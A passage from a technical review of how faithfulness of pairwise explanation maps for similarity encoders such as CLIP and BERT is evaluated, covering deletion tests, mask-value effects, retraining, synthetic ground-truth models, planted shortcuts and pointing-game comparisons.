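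In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much the filler can affect a model's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled 76.68% of the intact photographs correctly but only 0.5% of the altered ones. Copies of the network trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So only about 13 of the 76 percentage points that the original network lost reflect missing information.

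The choice of mask value can also change which explanation method scores best. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (*From Flexibility to Manipulation*, 2024) ran the same deletion test with two common mask values on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A lower score is better.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency (size of the derivative) | 20.23 | 22.96 |
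| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP ranks last when noise replaces the deleted parts and first when blur does. Wickstrøm and colleagues show that a researcher could exploit this to make a favoured method win, and they recommend ranking methods across many settings. They also warn against using black filler on images with a black background, where a deletion may change nothing. Black filler would have the same problem in the dark margins of the chest X-rays on which Kauffmann and colleagues found shared annotations.

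### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") as a remedy for classifiers. The tester computes a first-order map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked pixels in each with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network on the altered training images, so that its training data include the filler, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The map is better the further this accuracy falls below the accuracy obtained when the replaced pixels are chosen at random.

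For three image collections, ROAR took 540 modified datasets, with five networks trained on each. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that blocks negative gradients) were no better than random at finding the informative pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a map, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. But retraining does not remove every bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps.

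A more basic objection is that the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues show why this matters with an artificial example, in which a linear model learns to predict a label from 16 features, only four of which depend on the label. They delete the other 12 features first, which they treat as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy falls early without retraining, but with retraining it holds until they start deleting the four informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining is wrong.

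But by their formula, all 16 features share the same strong noise, so the linear model benefits from using the 12 uninformative ones to cancel it in the other four. Deleting them does hurt that model. After retraining, the new model cancels the noise with the four features alone. ROAR therefore shows which features hold information about the label, while the test without retraining, including the damage from deletion, shows what the original model depends on, which is what faithfulness is about.

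Retraining a large pretrained encoder is rarely practical. CLIP models learn from web-scale collections of captioned images, and ROAR would require repeating that training for every explanation method and every fraction of parts deleted. It is also unclear which parts to delete, because CLIP training compares every image in a batch with every caption, and a pairwise map marks different patches of an image as important for each caption. With batches of 64 pairs, the size Moeller and colleagues used to tune CLIP, one batch would need 4,096 maps and 64 masked versions of every image.

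Retraining could hide a shortcut. If a tester removed the logos from all the truck photographs and retrained CLIP, the new model would probably match the trucks by their shape. The scores would stay high, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the original model had not relied on the logos.

### Measuring how much a filler disturbs the model

Keeping the same model and measuring how much each mask value disturbs it takes less computation. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) delete random patches from a photograph in growing numbers and record the probability the classifier still gives to the original class. They average these probabilities to get the reference-out-of-model-scope score. A high score means that the classifier can still use what remains of the photograph, so its outputs on masked versions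 are more reliable.

The choice of filler changed the score more than the number, size or shape of the patches. Patches filled in by a diffusion model, a type of image generator, scored highest. Patches copied from other training photographs scored poorly because they contradict the rest of the picture, even though each is a natural image. The score also depends on the classifier's training. Of two networks with the same ResNet-50 design, one handled patches of constant colour far better because its training had included heavily altered images. If one encoder has a flatter deletion curve than another, the difference may therefore come from their training rather than their maps.

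With a vision transformer, a tester can also leave the deleted patches out altogether. For one such model, Blücher and colleagues found that this gave scores close to those for diffusion filling. The same could be done with the many CLIP versions that use a vision transformer as their image encoder. Baniecki and colleagues instead set deleted patches to zero after normalising the image, which amounts to filling them with an average colour. For captions, they hide the deleted tokens from the encoder's attention and keep the start and end markers.

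Blücher and colleagues also varied the filler, the number of patches and the classifier to get 40 versions of the deletion test. Deleting the most relevant parts first gave 17 different rankings of the explanation methods, and deleting the least relevant first gave 23. On the most-relevant-first test, integrated gradients ranked first among three methods when the filler was copied from training photographs, but last with diffusion filling.

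Subtracting one curve from the other left seven different rankings across the 40 versions, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Damage from the filler affects both curves, so the subtraction cancels much of it. The area reported in the FIxLIP paper is also a difference between two such curves, so its rankings may depend less on the mask value than rankings from tests that report only deletion. Nobody seems to have checked this for pairwise maps.

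The same study is relevant to the concern that FIxLIP does well because its fit uses the same mask values as its tests. For classifiers, Shapley values scored 0.47 when their filler matched the test's and 0.40 with the worst mismatch. A matching filler helped, but Shapley values beat LRP, which scored 0.35, even with the worst mismatch.

### Two blank images are a perfect match

The same measure breaks down when a tester masks two photographs at once. As the photographs fill up with the same colour, they start to resemble each other. Once both are fully masked, they are identical, and the encoder returns the same vector for both. Their cosine is then 1, the highest possible value, so deleting everything would seem harmless by this measure.

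Suppose two photographs have a cosine of 0.8, and each has a cosine of 0.3 with a blank image.

| First image | Second image | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 0.8 |
| intact | blank | 0.3 |
| blank | intact | 0.3 |
| blank | blank | 1 |

A joint deletion curve for this pair starts at 0.8 and ends at 1. It may fall as the matching parts disappear, then rise as the shared filler covers more of both images. The end of the curve can make a correct map look worse. With only one patch left in each photograph, two patches of plain sky probably give a higher similarity than two matching eyes, because they leave the images closer to blank.

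The same effect distorts what the map's entries add up to. Integrated Jacobians split up the difference

$$f(a,b) - f(a,r) - f(r,b) + f(r,r) = 0.8 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 1 = 1.2$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the photographs and $r$ is the blank. The entries therefore add up to 1.2 and not to the score of 0.8. A complete map that also has values for single parts and for pairs within one image, such as a Shapley–Taylor map, has to add up to the score of the intact pair minus that of the blank pair, which is −0.2. Neither total is an error, but a user who expects the numbers to explain a similarity of 0.8 will misread both maps.

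With a caption and an image, the three terms with a blank can at least be near zero, as Moeller and colleagues assume for CLIP, because the two blanks pass through different encoders. If all three terms equal a constant $c$, the entries add up to the score minus $c$, so with a score of 0.30 and a $c$ of 0.15 they add up to only half the score. Baniecki and colleagues checked that the score of the empty pair stays about constant for captions of different lengths, but that constant need not be zero.

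Moeller and colleagues also draw maps for two captions or two images, such as the pair of captions about the hot dog. In these cases both references pass through the same encoder, and with cosine similarity the last term is exactly 1. The assumption therefore cannot hold.

Hamilton and colleagues use blurred backgrounds, which avoid identical blanks in the two images. Two blurred photographs differ, but they keep their rough colours and layout, so their similarity score can still be high. In the same study, LIME and SBSM use average-colour backgrounds, so their maps describe a different masked score from the other methods' maps. In the object test, SBSM and SAM kept quite different regions but left the same similarity on ResNet50. Shared filler may also help to explain this, since similar censored areas raise the score whichever pixels remain.

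### Taking the blank out of the score

The adjusted encoders of Möller and colleagues avoid the problem, because subtracting the reference's embedding turns the reference into the zero vector, which scores zero with everything. A zero vector has no direction and therefore no cosine, which is why these encoders need a dot product. In the example, the new score of the pair is

$$(g(a)-g(r))\cdot(g(b)-g(r)) = 1.2$$

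if the original vectors have length 1. The map's entries now add up exactly to the model's score, but the model is a different one. A photograph compared with itself scores 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.4, and not 1.

The order of search results can change too. For example, a third photograph might have a cosine of 0.75 with the first and 0.1 with the blank. The original model ranks it below the second photograph (0.75 against 0.8), but the shifted model ranks it above (1.35 against 1.2).

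This is why the shifted models need further training. The best model loses little accuracy on the STS benchmark when scored with the cosine, but the map splits the dot product. With the dot product, the same model's rank correlation with human ratings is 82.6, 5 points below the standard model with its cosine. A follow-up, *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (2024), describes a model that allows exact maps and keeps the original's performance. It also describes approximate maps for unmodified models.

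A tester who does not want to change the model can subtract the blank scores from each measurement instead. The corrected score $c(S,S')$ from the random-mask test does this for any choice of kept parts. In the example, it is 1.2 for the intact pair and 0 for the blank pair, so the curve no longer ends on a false match. The corrected score still includes any distortion the filler causes in partly masked images.

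Normalising the curve is simpler but less reliable. The scale from the FIxLIP paper, with the blank pair at 0% and the intact pair at 100%, makes different pairs and models comparable, including models that multiply their cosines by different constants (about 100 for CLIP and 112 for SigLIP-2). It works if the blank pair scores well below the intact one. For the two photographs, the intact pair scores 0.8 and the blank pair scores 1, so the scale runs backwards. A masked version with a score of 0.3 comes out at

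$$\frac{0.3-1}{0.8-1} = 350\%$$

and a collapse in similarity looks like a huge gain. Before normalising, a tester should therefore check the score of the blank pair.

FIxLIP reduces the problem by giving more weight to lightly masked inputs. With $p = 0.7$ and 59 parts, an average of 41 parts stay visible, and fewer than one mask in a thousand hides more than half of them, so the fit rarely includes nearly blank inputs. The drawback is that light masking also makes it harder to detect matches that have a backup, such as the match between a brand name and one of two identical logos. A high $p$ also doesn't help the area test, which goes through every number of kept parts down to the last one, regardless of $p$.

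### Swapping one object in the caption

The alternative to masking is to change one natural input into another. Moeller and colleagues do this with hard negative captions, citing the objection by Hooker and colleagues to inputs unlike the training data. They replace one object in a matching caption with a plausible but wrong one, such as changing "a dog with a ball" to "a cat with a ball". They then check whether CLIP's score falls, and whether the relevance between the swapped word and the object's region in the image falls with it.

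They hand-annotated a sample of 100 image–caption pairs from COCO. They also used Hard Negative Captions (HNC), where a program generates each caption by filling in a template of subject, predicate and object.

| Share of pairs | COCO | HNC |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score falls | 95.2% | 89.1% |
| Relevance between word and region falls | 95.2% | 74.1% |

The first row tests CLIP, whose score nearly always falls when the caption names the wrong object. Only the second row tests the map. In at least 15% of the HNC pairs, the score fell but the relevance of the swapped word to the region did not. Either the map assigned the drop to other words or patches, or it did not capture the cause of the drop. The published shares do not distinguish these cases.

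A map can also score well on this test without containing any information about matches. A map that spread the score evenly over all word–patch pairs would lose relevance in every cell whenever the score fell, provided that the caption kept the same number of tokens. It would reach 95.2% on COCO and 89.1% on HNC, beating integrated Jacobians on HNC. A better test would measure whether relevance falls more at the swapped word than in the rest of the caption. It would also include the other methods, because Moeller and colleagues report this test only for integrated Jacobians.

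A swap also removes the evidence for the right object and adds evidence of a mismatch. CLIP often gives mismatches negative relevance. If "dog" adds 2 points to the score and "cat" subtracts 1, replacing "dog" with "cat" lowers the score by 3, even though "dog" contributed only 2.

Hard negatives test only part of what a pairwise map describes. They change the caption and never the image, because swapping an object in a photograph is much harder than swapping a word. They cover objects that have a name and a marked region, but not backgrounds, lettering or the relations between things. A pair of images has no caption to edit, so hard negatives cannot show whether CLIP matched the garbage trucks by their logos. An image generator could repaint the logo as plain metal, much as in the diffusion filling that Blücher and colleagues tested, but the tester would then have to check what else the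 generator had changed.

### Interventions the model was trained to handle

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions, such as replacing a token with a mask token. A faithful explanation must meet two conditions. Agreement means that its values predict the effects of those interventions to within a stated tolerance. Validity means that the model's training included the changed inputs or explicitly prepared the model for them. The paper's own language model, Steerling-8B, was trained to restore masked tokens, so its training included inputs in which a mask token stands for a missing word.

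Under this definition, a map can predict every masked score correctly and still not count as faithful if the encoder was never trained on masked inputs. FIxLIP's close fit to CLIP's masked scores is therefore evidence of agreement but not of validity. A poor fit to masked scores does not count against a map either, because the map may still be right about natural inputs. Of the tests so far, only the caption swaps come close to meeting both conditions.

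The condition is easier to meet for some text encoders. BERT was trained to fill in masked words, so a sentence with one or two mask tokens resembles its training inputs. The insertion test by Vasileiou and Eberle starts from a sentence made up entirely of mask tokens, so only its last steps produce sentences like those inputs.

Validity is arguably too strict a requirement for some uses. A face verification system will encounter people wearing scarves and sunglasses whether or not its training included them, so users need to know how it behaves on partly covered faces. Because the system may respond differently to a grey square than to a scarf, a test for this purpose should cover faces with the things that will cover them in practice.

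Developers who control the training can meet the condition by tuning the encoder on randomly masked images and captions. This takes one extra training run, whereas ROAR needs new models for every method and every share of deleted parts. The maps then explain the tuned encoder, so the developers have to deploy that one. Tuning does not solve the problem of the two blanks, because the encoder still gives two blank images the same vector. The tester still has to subtract the blank scores.

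## Test models whose reasons are known

Deletion tests need a mask value because nobody knows in advance what a trained encoder matches. A tester can avoid masking by training a network until its scores follow a chosen rule, such as the number of words two inputs share. The rule determines which pairs of parts should receive relevance, so the tester can compare each cell of a relevance map with the right answer.

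Eberle and colleagues ran such a test on short sequences of digits in 2020, and Vasileiou and Eberle ran one on sentences in 2024. Both measure agreement by average cosine similarity (ACS):

$$\text{ACS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_{i,j} R^{(n)}_{ij}\,T^{(n)}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(R^{(n)}_{ij}\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(T^{(n)}_{ij}\big)^2}}$$

Here $R^{(n)}$ is the map for the $n$-th pair of inputs, and $T^{(n)}$ is the table of known matches, with a 1 for every correct pair and a 0 elsewhere. In the two-feature model, the true map has an ACS of 1 and the wrong map has an ACS of 0, although one-sided deletion could not distinguish them. Doubling every entry of a map leaves its ACS unchanged, so it tests how the map distributes relevance but not whether the entries add up to the model's similarity score.

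### Matching digits

Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matches between two random sequences of six digits. Each digit enters the network as a list of ten non-negative numbers, and the lists for different digits are correlated so that the task is not too easy. The network has 60 inputs per sequence, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a 50-dimensional embedding. After 10,000 training steps, its mean squared error was 0.001. A map for this network has 3,600 entries, which they summed in blocks to get one value for each of the 36 pairs of digits.

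| Method | Entry | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | $(x_i x'_j)^2$ | 0.31 |
| Curvature | $(\partial^2 y/\partial x_i\,\partial x'_j)^2$ | 0.30 |
| Hessian × Product | $x_i x'_j\,\partial^2 y/\partial x_i\,\partial x'_j$ | 0.77 |
| BiLRP, $\gamma = 0.09$ | by relevance propagation | 0.89 |

The results table gives no score for an uninformative map, such as one with the same positive number in all 36 cells. Such a map has a cosine of $\sqrt{m}/6$ with a table of $m$ matches. If equal digits count as a match at any position, two random sequences have 3.6 matches on average, so the average cosine is about 0.3. Saliency and curvature do no better. Saliency had little chance of succeeding, since its formula uses the inputs and ignores the network.

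BiLRP's lead over Hessian × Product is less impressive than it looks. The two methods are the same when $\gamma = 0$, and Eberle and colleagues compared values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 on the same measure they report. BiLRP with the best $\gamma$ therefore could not score lower than Hessian × Product. They averaged over many pairs, so a gain of 0.12 is unlikely to be luck. But the test can't show that $\gamma = 0.09$ is a good choice elsewhere, and they did not use that value for any other network. For the VGG-16 maps of the birds and the white calf, they set $\gamma$ to 0.5 in the lower layers and reduced it in steps to 0 at the top. Kauffmann and colleagues used the default settings of a software package. The score of 0.89 was not measured with any of these settings.

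### Counting shared nouns

Vasileiou and Eberle used real sentences for this test. They fine-tuned BERT to predict how many nouns and proper nouns two sentences from the STS benchmark have in common, so the known matches are the pairs of identical nouns. The rank correlation between predicted and true counts was 0.94 on the training pairs and 0.89 on the test pairs. BiLRP reached an ACS of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the dot products of token embeddings and 0.62 for Hessian × Product.

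The token embeddings mostly linked identical words of any kind, with no preference for nouns. Hessian × Product did prefer nouns, but it also produced considerable negative relevance. It may seem odd that the method that ignores parts of speech scored higher, but the cosine explains why. Suppose two sentences share two nouns and also the words "the" and "on". A map with a 1 for each of the four shared words has a cosine of

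$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{4}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.71$$

with the known matches. A program that only compares spelling would score this well, so BiLRP's 0.81 should be read against a baseline of about 0.7 and not against zero. Sentence pairs that share many words but few nouns would separate the methods better.

### Same outputs, different reasons

For the digit test, Eberle and colleagues reason that the trained network is an exact functional copy of the rule, so explanations of the two models' scores should be the same. The network does copy the rule on digit sequences, but it accepts any list of 60 numbers, and most such lists don't encode digits. Two networks can agree on every digit sequence and differ on all other inputs, including the slightly altered sequences that determine derivatives.

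A simplified version of the test shows the consequences. Let each sequence have three digits, and let each digit be a list of ten numbers with a 1 in its own place and 0 elsewhere. An encoder that follows the rule has one output for each digit value, and the output for 3 counts the 3s in the sequence. Now alter this one output by adding half the sum of the first digit's ten numbers and subtracting half the sum of the second digit's. Both sums are always 1, so the changes cancel and every score stays the same. For the sequences 8, 2, 3 and 5, 6, 3, the rule has a single match, between the two 3s. Hessian × Product gives the altered network this map:

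| | 5 | 6 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The entries add up to 1, the correct score, but the map's cosine with the known matches is only 0.67. The map still describes the altered network correctly. If a tester replaces digits with zeros and measures the pair effects, every measurement equals the corresponding entry in the table.

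Training does not remove such quirks. Plain gradient descent changes the first layer's weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. A pattern that adds up the input numbers for the first digit and subtracts those for the second gives zero for every digit sequence, so training doesn't change how much of that pattern the random starting weights contain. The digits in the real test are correlated, which leaves room for similar patterns.

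Some of the negative entries that Eberle and colleagues call spurious may therefore be real effects in their network. BiLRP with a positive $\gamma$ favours positive contributions and suppresses negative ones, even if the network has real negative effects. Since the known matches are all positive, this bias raises BiLRP's score on the test. A tester could estimate how much by measuring the 36 pair effects in the trained network and comparing each map with those as well as with the rule.

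Relevance propagation can produce different maps for networks that give the same output on every possible input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves this with the function $x_1x_2x_3$. For inputs of 2, 3 and 4 the output is 24, and the propagation rule the paper examines splits relevance evenly between two factors. The inputs therefore get relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first.

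| Order of multiplication | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both networks, so the two rows differ only because of the order of the calculation.

The proof concerns AttnLRP, a version of LRP that passes relevance through a transformer's attention weights. Vasileiou and Eberle treat those weights as constants, which avoids this particular problem. But You and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the same fault in LRP's treatment of rectifier layers, and Eberle and colleagues derived BiLRP for such layers. BiLRP is built from LRP runs on each encoder, so it inherits the fault when $\gamma$ is above 0. Hessian × Product always gives identical functions the same explanation, because their derivatives are identical. It still scored lower than BiLRP in the digit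 test, at 0.77 against 0.89.

Results from You and colleagues give some support to holding attention weights constant. On two sets of texts classified by BERT, this version of LRP agreed better than AttnLRP with the effect of leaving out single words, although AttnLRP did better on insertion and deletion tests. These classifiers take one input, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison for pairwise maps.

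### What the noun counter needs to know

The noun test's rule leaves out information that the network needs to follow it. "Run" is a noun in "a run" and a verb in "they run", so a network that counts nouns has to look at the neighbouring words. A faithful map may therefore give some relevance to "a", and this lowers its ACS. A transformer can also copy information about a word to another position in its hidden layers. A map made from late token embeddings may then link positions that do not hold the noun, and may still be correct about where the network keeps the information.

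The network had also not fully learned the rule. Its mean squared error was 0.21 on the training pairs and 0.87 on the test pairs, so on new sentences its score was typically off by almost one noun. The typical error in the digit test was about 0.03. If two sentences share two nouns and the network's score is 3, something else must have contributed the extra point, and a faithful map should show that contribution. An ACS below 1 therefore reflects errors in the network as well as errors in the map.

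A tester can use those errors, because a faithful map should have a higher ACS on sentence pairs that the network counts correctly than on pairs it gets wrong. A method that scored equally well on both groups would be showing what a person expects, regardless of what the network did. The published average of 0.81 does not separate the two groups.

Building the reasons into the weights avoids much of the trouble. Eberle and colleagues came close to this with a network for comparing scanned astronomical tables from old textbooks. They trained its lower layers on a few hundred labelled digits to mark where each digit appears on a page. They wrote the upper layers by hand to detect two digits side by side and count how often each of the 100 possible combinations occurs on the page, so the score depends only on shared combinations. For two tables with identical contents, BiLRP linked the right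 digits, even when they were in different places on the page. The map for layer 17 of VGG-16 did not distinguish between different digit pairs and put some relevance on the tables' borders.

They present the result as evidence that the new network works. Because the upper layers can only match digit pairs, it is also evidence that BiLRP works. But the result covers only one pair of tables, judged by eye. With hand-written upper layers, a tester could list the right matches for hundreds of table pairs and compute the ACS for each method.

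### Planted shortcuts

Users mostly want to know whether an encoder relies on something like a logo or a hospital label, and tests with digits and nouns are far from that case. A closer test needs an encoder trained to rely on a known artefact. Adebayo and colleagues trained such classifiers. For similarity models, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) provide the data in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They add a meaningless identifier to each image and the same one to its matching caption, so an encoder can find the right caption by comparing identifiers and ignoring what the picture shows.

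They fine-tuned CLIP on such pairs and trained VSE++, a smaller image–caption model, from scratch. The pairs came from COCO and Flickr30k, another collection of photographs with five captions each. Both models mainly learned the identifiers. Two methods meant to reduce shortcut learning helped, but neither matched the performance of models trained without identifiers.

Bleeker and colleagues measure the shortcut by comparing the models' performance with and without identifiers. Nobody seems to have run pairwise maps on these encoders yet. The test could go as follows:

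1. Tune one copy of CLIP on pairs with identifiers and another copy on the same pairs without them.
2. Add matching identifiers to new image–caption pairs and compute maps for both copies.
3. For each map, calculate the share of relevance in the cells that join the identifier in the caption to the identifier in the image.
4. Measure the pair effect of the two identifiers in each copy.

A faithful method should give these cells a large share in the first copy and a small share in the second. The test needs the second copy because Adebayo and colleagues found that some first-order maps highlight a planted signal even in classifiers that do not use it. It needs the pair effects because ordinary CLIP already responds to lettering, so the second copy may respond to the identifiers too. ACS would be the wrong measure here because the first copy relies mainly but perhaps not entirely on the shortcut,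 so the tester knows which cells should be strong but not what the rest of the map should look like.

*Explainable Face Recognition* (2020) builds the known reason into the test images instead of the model. Its "inpainting game" starts from two photographs of the same person, the probe and the mate. A copy of the mate, subtly altered in one region such as the eyes, nose or mouth, counts as a different person. The explanation method must mark the pixels that match the probe to the mate rather than to the altered copy. The test then blends the probe with an altered version of the probe that the method never saw, and measures how quickly the marked pixels flip the match to the other identity. Pixels marked outside the altered region count as false alarms.

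This design replaces parts of a face with parts of another plausible face, so it needs no grey squares or blur. Because the mate and its altered copy are the same everywhere else, any difference between their similarity scores must come from the altered region. The game tests first-order maps, but it would also suit pairwise maps. A tester could compute one map for the probe and the mate and another for the probe and the altered copy, then check whether the maps differ mostly in the altered region. Faithful maps may also differ elsewhere, since changing the eyes can change how the encoder represents the whole face.

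### Checking a map's conclusion by other means

Nobody knows in advance which matches are right for an encoder in everyday use. A map can still suggest a claim about the encoder that a separate experiment can test, but how much the experiment confirms depends on how closely it follows the map.

Eberle and colleagues compared maps for two layers of VGG-16 on faces and on illustrations from old textbooks. At layer 31, the last before the classifier, the maps concentrated on a few features, such as the eyes or the nose. At layer 17 they covered more of the image. Eberle and colleagues inferred that the top layer had become too specialised in its original task to match other images well, and tested this by training linear classifiers on five layers.

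| Images | Classes | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFI faces | 605 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| LFW faces | 61 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Textbook illustrations | 111 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Accuracy falls from layer 17 to layer 31 on all three collections, as they predicted. But it falls by 0.43 for UFI and only 0.02 for the illustrations, although the maps narrowed for both. They drew the maps for one pair of images from each collection. Layer 31 also has fewer features than layer 17 for images of this size (2,048 against 16,384 for the faces), which could lower accuracy by itself. The accuracies confirm that the top layer transfers badly to faces, but they would be the same if the true reason were the chin and the map's lines were wrongly drawn between the eyes.

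Another conclusion in the same study has not been checked independently. To measure the stability of VGG-16's similarity in sports videos, Eberle and colleagues computed the ratio of its similarity across neighbouring frames to its similarity across all frames. The ratio rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31. BiLRP attributed part of this to a corner flag behind a football player and to a small red object on a golf course. Eberle and colleagues warn that the ratio may overstate how well the network recognises moving bodies. Painting out the flag and the red object and recomputing the ratio would test this directly.

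Kauffmann and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on the garbage trucks, adding a logo to every truck image. Accuracy clearly fell only for CLIP, the one encoder whose maps had pointed to the logo, and the drop was 18 of the 400 test images. With the logo added, 55.1% of the CLIP classifier's errors were trucks wrongly labelled as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. A general weakness to altered images would not have pushed the errors into the one class that the logo came from.

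They then removed the channels of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, a few at a time.

| Channels removed | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy with logo added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

The gap closes step by step, and accuracy on the original images hardly changes until 20 channels are removed. This is good evidence that CLIP's text detectors cause the mistake and that the classifier can work without them.

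The evidence from photographs of fish is weaker. For pairs of these photographs, the maps for CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins highlighted the people holding the fish, while the map for an ordinary classifier highlighted the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore measured accuracy separately on photographs that contain people, after reweighting the 16 fish classes so that the presence of a person no longer helped predict the class.

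| Encoder | All images | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| BarlowTwins | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Ordinary classifier | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

BarlowTwins loses 7.5 points on photographs with people, compared with 2.0 for the ordinary classifier, which is consistent with the maps. The evidence that CLIP relies on people is weak, since it loses only 2.7 points. SimCLR loses about as much with people (3.6 points) as without them (3.8). The ordinary classifier, which should not depend on people, loses 4.3 points without them, more than any of the other three. The types of error also agree with the maps, but less clearly than they did with the trucks. More than 70% of the errors of SimCLR and BarlowTwins fell into the six classes in which people appear most often, compared with 55.4% for the ordinary classifier. The photographs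 with and without people are also different pictures, not edited versions of the same ones, so a fish in someone's hands may be harder to recognise for other reasons.

For the chest X-rays, the BiLRP maps linked printed annotations, but the evidence that the model relies on them is correlational. PubMedCLIP's vectors cluster more closely by the source of a scan than by diagnosis. The classifier got every scan from the single-hospital source right, and all its false alarms came from the mixed source. Reliance on annotations would produce this pattern, but so would differences in equipment or image quality between hospitals. Kauffmann and colleagues also drew first-order LRP maps of the classifier, which highlighted annotations too. This adds little support, because BiLRP is built from the same propagation rules and would share their errors. Covering the annotations and measuring the similarity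 again would distinguish reliance on annotations from reliance on other differences between hospitals.

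## Comparison with matches marked by people

A tester who does not know an encoder's real matches can still compare a map with the matches that people would make. If a caption mentions a clock, an annotator can draw a box around the clock in the photograph, and the tester can check whether the map links the word to the patches inside the box. Large collections of such boxes already exist, and the test needs no mask value or specially trained encoder. The test directly measures plausibility. Whether it also provides evidence about faithfulness depends on what the tester compares.

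### The pointing game

Moeller and colleagues ran this test on about 3,500 image–caption pairs from COCO, 8,000 from Flickr30k and 500 from HNC. They kept an object only if the image contained a single one of its kind and its box was larger than one patch. For each object they took the tokens that name it and added up the map's entries for those tokens, which gives one relevance value per patch. They then computed two scores:

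- Pointing game accuracy is the share of objects for which the patch with the highest value lies inside the box.
- Pointing game energy is the share of the positive relevance that lies inside the box.

Suppose the entries for "clock" add up to 6 inside the clock's box, 3 on the wall around it and −2 on a chair. The energy is 6/(6 + 3), or 0.67, with the negative value left out. If the strongest single patch is on the wall, the map still counts as a miss for accuracy.

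The table gives the results on COCO, in percent, for the original OpenAI model and for the LAION model after tuning on COCO.

| Method | OpenAI, accuracy | OpenAI, median energy | LAION, accuracy | LAION, median energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0 | 72.3 | 83.2 | 71.1 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6 | 38.6 | 58.4 | 32.5 |
| ITSM, hidden layer | 38.1 | 29.8 | 34.6 | 30.5 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9 | 27.9 | 37.8 | 28.8 |
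| ITSM, output layer | 21.4 | 18.1 | 30.3 | 22.8 |

Integrated Jacobians leads by a wide margin on both models. With the OpenAI model the five methods come in the same order on Flickr30k, where integrated Jacobians reaches an accuracy of 72.1% and Interaction-CAM 51.4%. (The published Flickr30k scores for Interaction-CAM are identical for the two models, so one pair may be a copying error.)

The comparison has no uninformative map as a baseline. A map with the same positive value everywhere has an energy equal to the share of the image that the box covers, so it would score 30% on an object whose box covers 30% of the image. Photographers also tend to put their subject near the middle, so a map that always pointed there would be right some of the time. Without these baselines, it is hard to say whether 21.4% is better or worse than chance.

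There is also no first-order control. Many captions describe a photograph with one dominant object, and a first-order map would often highlight that object whichever word the tester selected.

The pointing game measures something that one-sided deletion misses. On the tuned LAION model, Interaction-CAM came second in the pointing game but did worse than random order on image deletion. InteractionLIME did slightly better than random on deletion but was far behind Interaction-CAM in the pointing game. The results can differ because deletion ranks patches by their totals over the whole caption, including words such as "a" and "on", while the pointing game uses only the entries for one object's name. A map with correct entries for "clock" can therefore do well in the pointing game even if its entries for the other words are wrong.

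### Four images in a grid

Baniecki and colleagues designed a test that a map can't pass just by highlighting the most prominent object. They combined four ImageNet photographs into one image and paired it with a caption naming one to four of the objects, for example a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball. Ten classes with 50 photographs each, arranged in ten combinations, gave 500 images for each number of named objects.

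A positive value between a word and a patch counts as right if the patch belongs to the photograph that the word names. A negative value counts as right if the patch belongs to one of the other photographs. The score is the share of all relevance that is right:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k \big(P_k^{\text{in}} + N_k^{\text{out}}\big)}{\sum_k \big(P_k^{\text{in}} + N_k^{\text{in}} + P_k^{\text{out}} + N_k^{\text{out}}\big)}$$

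For each named object $k$, $P$ and $N$ are the total sizes of the positive and negative values, inside and outside the photograph of that object. These results are for the smaller CLIP model, for which Baniecki and colleagues give a random baseline of 0.25.

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
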